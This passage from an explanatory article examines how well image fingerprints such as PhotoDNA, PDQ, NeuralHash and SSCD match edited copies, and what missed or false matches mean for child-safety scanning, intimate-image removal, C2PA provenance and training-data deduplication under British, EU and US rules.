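Crops are harder still, because they have four settings (width, height, and horizontal and vertical position). Dividing each into 20 slices gives 160,000 combinations, compared with 20 for rotation alone. A certificate would also have to cover combined edits, since people often rotate a picture and then compress it. Tramèr and Boneh proved for a simple classifier that combining pixel noise with rotation can cause more errors than either does alone, so separate certificates for the two would not cover a copy with both edits.

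## What does a missed copy mean for the services that rely on matching?

A missed match can leave a known picture of child abuse in circulation, or just one duplicate photograph in a collection of a hundred million. The consequences of a false match vary just as much, from a police investigation to the loss of one photograph from a collection. A fingerprint that works well enough for one service may therefore be useless to another.

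### Known child abuse material

PhotoDNA is the most widely used tool for finding known child sexual abuse material. The European Commission counted more than 150 organisations using it in 2023, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel name Gmail, Facebook, Reddit and Discord among the platforms that use it. Facebook's owner, Meta, uses PDQ for the same purpose.

If a service misses a copy, the picture stays online, where more people can see and save it, and the service may have no reason to report the account that posted it. If the service wrongly matches an innocent picture, a stranger may look at a private photograph, and its owner may lose their account or come under investigation.

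A service that misses one copy may still catch the person who shared it. If a hash misses half of all edited copies and an account uploads ten of them, the chance of missing all ten is about one in a thousand, assuming the misses are independent. But someone who mirrors one picture may well mirror the rest, and a hash that can't handle mirror images could then miss them all. If the aim is to take the pictures down, every missed copy matters, even when the service catches the uploader.

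Child-safety organisations strongly support hash matching. *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from Britain's culture department (DCMS), quotes Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove such material. She calls the technology "tried and trusted" and says that for victims, knowing that more platforms can stop the sharing is "a lifeline".

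Swirsky doesn't discuss edited copies, and the case for hash matching doesn't depend on them. Platforms routinely compress and resize pictures, but this hardly changes most hashes, so matching can find copies that people pass on unedited. If these are the great majority, a hash that fails on every rotated picture still finds most copies. Neither of the studies at the centre of the dispute over these hashes measured how common edited copies are. In both, the researchers used ordinary photographs and chose which edits to make.

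### The dispute over scanning on people's devices

Apple's 2021 plan would have moved part of the check from the company's servers to the user's phone. Governments are interested in this approach, called client-side scanning, because end-to-end encryption stops a service from seeing the pictures it carries, but a program on the sender's device can check a picture before encrypting it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Britain and the EU have proposed such scanning.

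Apple withdrew its plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, although NeuralHash remains on its devices. Critics of client-side scanning warn that governments could extend it from abuse material to political dissent, or use it to identify whistleblowers and journalists, and more accurate matching would not prevent this.

Struppek and colleagues conclude that NeuralHash is "in no way robust" against people who alter pictures, for example by rotating them, without any knowledge of the network. They also expect that neural hashes on people's own devices will probably always be vulnerable to optimised edits, because anyone can examine software that runs there. Whoever controls the scanner could also misuse it by spreading manipulated pictures on social media so that the system flags people who download them.

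Madden and colleagues argue that much of the criticism of PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash is unjustified. Their main evidence comes from testing optimised edits on 100 pictures. Their simulated attacker could see the hashes but not the program that produced them, had about 5,000 tries per picture, and could alter the picture only moderately. The table gives the share of pictures for which the most successful method changed more than 10 per cent and more than 30 per cent of the hash bits.

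| Hash | More than 10% of bits changed | More than 30% of bits changed |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 100% | 92% |
| PDQ | 64% | 1% |
| NeuralHash | 99% | 28% |

Madden and colleagues count only changes of more than 30 per cent as successful. By that standard PDQ does very well, NeuralHash has mixed results and PhotoDNA fails. But PDQ's developers recommend a threshold of about 12 per cent, which is much closer to the first column, and Apple's scanner would have missed a copy after a single flipped bit. The table therefore gives little support for the claim that these hashes are robust under the matching rules that PDQ's developers recommended and Apple planned.

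Some earlier attacks were less practical because they needed millions of queries or changed the picture more visibly. A company that runs its hash on a server can limit how often anyone queries it. Such limits offer less protection for client-side scanning, because researchers have already extracted NeuralHash from both a Mac and an iPhone and can run it as often as they like.

The two sides hardly disagree about ordinary edits. In Madden and colleagues' own test, rotation by random angles defeated all three hashes. They believe training on edited pictures can fix this weakness, but did not test this. Struppek and colleagues also think such training might help, against both optimised and ordinary edits.

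The results for SSCD suggest that both are partly right. Training on edited copies made it far better than PDQ at recognising crops, but it still failed on most screenshots and on pictures pasted into larger ones. Such training also works only for learned hashes, since PhotoDNA and PDQ have no network to retrain. A retrained NeuralHash would need a new registry.

Madden and colleagues tested another defence, which flips a random share of each hash's bits to confuse an attacker. Flipping 10 per cent reduced the best success rate against PhotoDNA from 92 to 27 per cent. But this defence could not work with a rule that requires identical hashes, because even an unedited copy would differ from its original in about 10 of NeuralHash's 96 bits. Under a rule that tolerates some differing bits, the random flips would use up part of the allowance for real edits. If the flips are independent of the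 edit, a slightly cropped copy that would normally differ from its original in about 6 NeuralHash bits would differ in about 14.

Struppek and colleagues have the stronger case on client-side scanning as Apple designed it, because exact matching would miss nearly all rotated and cropped copies. Their results are weaker evidence against a server that accepts near matches, and they give little indication of how many circulating copies such a server would find.

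### Intimate images shared without consent

Hash matching can also stop people from uploading an intimate picture again after a service has removed it. A missed copy can still harm the person in the picture even if the service finds all the others, because friends, relatives or colleagues may see it. That person then has to find the copy and report the picture again. The *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*, from Britain's technology department (DSIT), lists reducing reliance on repeated reports from victims as one aim of the country's new measures.

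A false match usually leads a service to block a harmless picture, but some wrongful removals happen even when the fingerprint works correctly. The memorandum notes concerns about databases of unverified hashes, whose operators have not checked that the underlying pictures show intimate image abuse. If somebody submits the hash of an ordinary photograph, a perfect fingerprint will match every copy, and the service may remove them all.

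Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse, published in May, recommends that certain services use hash matching with a database at least as good as StopNCII.org's, which Ofcom calls the leading one. According to the law firm Wiggin, the measure covers large search engines and large services with a medium risk of such abuse. It also covers high-risk services if they host pornography, share or store files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in Britain.

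Ofcom (2026) told platforms to have hash matching in place by 30 September or prove that their other systems limit the spread of these images. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), which focuses on hash matching, was still open in late October. SWGfL, the charity behind StopNCII.org, says its service is the most efficient and effective way for platforms to comply, though it has an interest in promoting that service.

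Official descriptions differ on what counts as a copy. The DSIT memorandum recommends perceptual hashing but says hash matching detects "identical images". Ofcom refers to "the same or similar versions" of an image, which is closer to how perceptual hashes work. Neither description specifies whether a service has to find a mirrored or heavily cropped copy.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. If "identical" has its everyday meaning, a service might comply even if it removes only exact duplicates and leaves mirrored copies online.

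### British and European rules on abuse material

Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) on additional safety measures, updated on 16 November 2026 with final decisions, extends its recommendation on hash matching to more services and clarifies that the recommendation applies to pornography sites. It also recommends hash matching for terrorist content and bans for users who share child sexual abuse material. The IWF, a charity, says in *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* that its evidence shaped the new rules.

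The government laid the measures before Parliament the same day, and they still had to complete the parliamentary process before taking effect. According to the DSIT memorandum, services may choose other measures if they can show that these meet their duties equally well, although the DCMS press release says that pornography sites "must" use the technology. A service that follows all the relevant recommendations counts as complying with its duties.

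False matches are more harmful when they lead to bans. A service that only removes a wrongly matched picture can restore it later, but a wrongly banned user may lose contacts and years of messages in the meantime. A threshold acceptable for removing pictures may therefore be too loose for banning people.

Britain may also set accuracy standards for the technology. Under the Online Safety Act, a "technology notice" can require a service to use accredited tools. Ofcom sent its final advice on these notices to the government in May 2026. It can't issue any until the Secretary of State approves minimum standards of accuracy and Ofcom or another body accredits tools that meet them. If the standards cover rotated and cropped copies, which fingerprints pass could depend on which edits are included and how strong they are.

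In the EU, the difficulty is whether services may scan private messages at all. A temporary exception to the EU's ePrivacy rules, due to expire in April 2026, allowed messaging and email services to look for child abuse material voluntarily. The IWF, which says the exception has lapsed, is campaigning for the EU to restore its detection laws.

### Recovering a picture's lost history

A fingerprint can also reconnect a picture with a record of where it came from. C2PA, a standard for content provenance, attaches a signed record called a manifest to a media file. The manifest lists the file's origin and edits, and a cryptographic link ties it to the file's exact bytes. Taking a screenshot or recompressing an upload breaks that link or removes the manifest.

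C2PA therefore allows a second kind of link, called a soft binding, which can be a fingerprint or an invisible watermark. With a fingerprint, the publisher registers the picture's code with its manifest, so anyone who finds a copy without the manifest can look it up. A watermark stores a key to the manifest in the pixels. In September 2026, C2PA's list of approved methods had 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints.

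When the lookup misses a copy, the picture appears without its history, as most pictures online do. A false match can be worse because it gives the picture another picture's history. A misleading image might appear to come from a news agency that never published it. Provenance services therefore have good reason to choose strict thresholds, even if they miss some edited copies.

A larger registry needs a stricter threshold. For ten million entries, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* calculates that a false-match rate of one in a billion pairs would keep the chance of any false match below 1 per cent per query. The benchmark could not test a threshold that strict, but tightening the false-match limit from one in ten million pairs to one in a hundred million reduced detection from 61.2 to 57.1 per cent for DINOv2-S and from 71.2 to 69.7 per cent for SSCD.

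### Combining a fingerprint with a watermark

The benchmark also tested whether the two kinds of soft binding make up for each other's failures. The researchers, who work for a provenance company that developed none of the methods, added a watermark called TrustMark to the registered pictures and then edited them. They counted a copy as covered if the system could read the right key from the watermark or find the right original by fingerprint.

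TrustMark alone covered 62 per cent of the edited copies. The last column of the table gives the share of pictures whose fingerprint stopped matching the unmarked original when the watermark was added, before any other edit.

| Fingerprint | Covered by the fingerprint alone | Covered by either | Pushed past the threshold by the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge winner | 76% | 78% | 9% |
| SSCD | 68% | 72% | 17.7% |
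| DINOv2-S | 61% | 69% | 5.7% |
| PDQ | 49% | 64% | 0.3% |
| ISCC Image-Code | 47% | 66% | 62.0% |

Together, the watermark and DINOv2-S detected only 69 per cent of the copies. They would have detected about 85 per cent if they had failed independently, but they often missed the same ones. Both failed on large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, screenshots, and copies pasted onto another photograph.

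The watermark and DINOv2-S did complement each other on milder edits. The watermark was more robust to noise, added text and emoji, and DINOv2-S was more robust to padding, skewing and a 5-degree rotation, which moved the watermark out of the grid its decoder uses.

The challenge winner alone caught more copies than DINOv2-S and the watermark combined, and adding the watermark to it gained only two points. But the winner and SSCD were both trained on data licensed for non-commercial research, so the benchmark's researchers advise that commercial services can't use either model as released. For those services, combining DINOv2-S with a watermark may be more practical.

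The 69 per cent is also an upper limit on what this pair could achieve in practice, because a working system must handle wrong keys. TrustMark's decoder returned a valid-looking key for 2.71 per cent of edited pictures that had never carried a watermark. The service must therefore check that each key exists in its registry, just as it checks a fingerprint against a threshold.

The last column shows why a publisher should add the watermark first and then fingerprint the version it publishes.

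Even a correct match doesn't prove that a picture is authentic, since somebody may have altered part of it. People can also force false matches. With full access to the fingerprint, the researchers made unrelated pictures match a chosen registry entry in 87 per cent of attempts against the challenge winner and 60 per cent against SSCD. They changed no colour value by more than 4 grey levels. Against PDQ they succeeded in only 6 per cent of attempts, even with changes of up to 16 levels. The fingerprints that coped best with ordinary edits were also the easiest to force into false matches. The researchers therefore recommend treating a match as a pointer to a possible record that somebody still has to confirm.

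European law makes these choices more pressing, because the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated pictures in a machine-readable way that is as robust as technically feasible. The EU postponed this duty to 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't specify a marking method or how many edited copies must keep a readable mark.

### Removing duplicates from training data

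Developers of image generators use fingerprints to remove duplicates from their training data. Repeated pictures give some subjects too much weight and make a model more likely to memorise and reproduce them. A missed match leaves a duplicate in the data, and a false match removes a picture that should have stayed. Neither directly harms anyone who uploaded a picture, so developers can accept error rates that would be unacceptable in child protection.

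*MONET* describes how a team reduced 2.9 billion image-caption pairs to 103.8 million. After removing repeated web addresses, the team used pHash to find copies that differed only in compression or size. These two steps removed about 19.7 million duplicates within individual sources and another 1.94 million after the sources were merged and filtered.

A second pass used SSCD to find duplicates that pHash had missed. For each picture, a search index found the 64 nearest embeddings. The team treated two pictures as duplicates if their cosine similarity was above 0.75, and kept the version with the better resolution and the higher score for visual appeal. This removed another 5.22 million pictures, about 4.5 per cent of what remained after the first pass, including mirrored, cropped and recoloured copies.

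Running pHash first saves work because it removes the easy duplicates before the neural network runs. With the network as a second step, pHash also doesn't need a threshold loose enough to catch mirrored and cropped copies, which would have deleted many unrelated pictures.

SSCD's developers recommend the 0.75 threshold because about 90 per cent of the matches above it were correct on their own test data. If one in ten of *MONET*'s matches were wrong, the team would have deleted roughly half a million pictures unnecessarily, less than 0.5 per cent of the collection. That loss would hardly matter when training an image generator, but a child-protection service could not accuse people based on matches with that error rate. *MONET*'s actual error rate may well be lower, since the team checked samples of its matches and found that pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates.

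Deduplication with SSCD probably leaves some duplicates behind. SSCD often misses a copy that fills only part of a larger picture, so a collection could keep both a photograph and a screenshot or collage that contains it.

### What operators can do

A service that needs to find more edited copies can run several fingerprints on each picture. PDQ works well on noisy pictures, and it can also handle mirror flips and quarter turns if the service compares all eight orientations. A learned fingerprint can catch many of the crops and slight rotations that PDQ misses. The benchmark puts the computing cost for a million pictures at about $1.29 for PDQ and $0.66 for DINOv2-S, so running both would cost about $2, excluding the cost of decoding the pictures and searching the registry.

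If a service accepts a match by either fingerprint, the false matches add up too, as they do when it compares eight orientations. The service can tighten both thresholds to make up for this. Or it might, for example, remove a picture automatically if both fingerprints match and send it to a reviewer if only one does.

Adding a new type of fingerprint is harder when the registry holds only hashes, because someone who still has the original images must compute the new fingerprints. Comparing eight orientations with PDQ avoids this problem.

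Matching cannot find a picture that nobody has registered. In its November decisions, Ofcom also recommends that certain services use technology that detects previously unknown child sexual abuse images. This could be a classifier, which analyses what a picture shows without comparing it with a registry. A classifier might also detect a known picture that somebody has cropped too heavily for its fingerprint to match. It would be much less useful for intimate images, because the picture itself doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to share it.

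Human reviewers can catch false matches before anyone loses an account. Ofcom's *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* advises services to review a larger share of matches if they use unverified hashes or set their system to find as many copies as possible, unless other technology verifies the matches. The workload depends heavily on the pictures. At NeuralHash's collision rate on celebrity portraits, a service that checked a million portraits a day against a registry of a million others would have about 625 false matches a day to review. Reviewers, like the second hash in Apple's plan, can't recover copies that the first hash missed.

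An operator needs to know which edits its own users make. Suppose that 90 of every 100 known copies have only been recompressed, 7 have been cropped and 3 mirrored. A hash that handles compression but misses every cropped or mirrored copy would still find 90 per cent. On a service where half of the copies are screenshots, the same hash might find less than half. The mix can change over time, especially if people learn which edits the system misses.

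An operator can test a system by taking pictures it may lawfully keep, editing them as its users do, and counting missed matches separately for each edit. It should also measure false matches on unregistered pictures from its own traffic, including near-copies, at the threshold it plans to use. If a test finds no false matches among n independent pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million therefore takes about 30 million pairs with no false matches.

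A test with thousands of queries can also be much less informative than it seems. In the benchmark's video test, the researchers set thresholds to allow false matches for 1 per cent of queries, but the rate on new clips was 3.2 to 6.8 per cent. They had set the thresholds using 500 queries made from only 20 clips, some of which came from the same films.

Finally, the test should cover every type of machine that will compute hashes. The benchmark's researchers hashed the same 200 image files on a server and a laptop. PDQ gave identical results on both, but an older hash called Marr–Hildreth gave different results for 89 per cent of the files. For 23 files, the difference exceeded the matching threshold, so the system would have missed an unedited copy.
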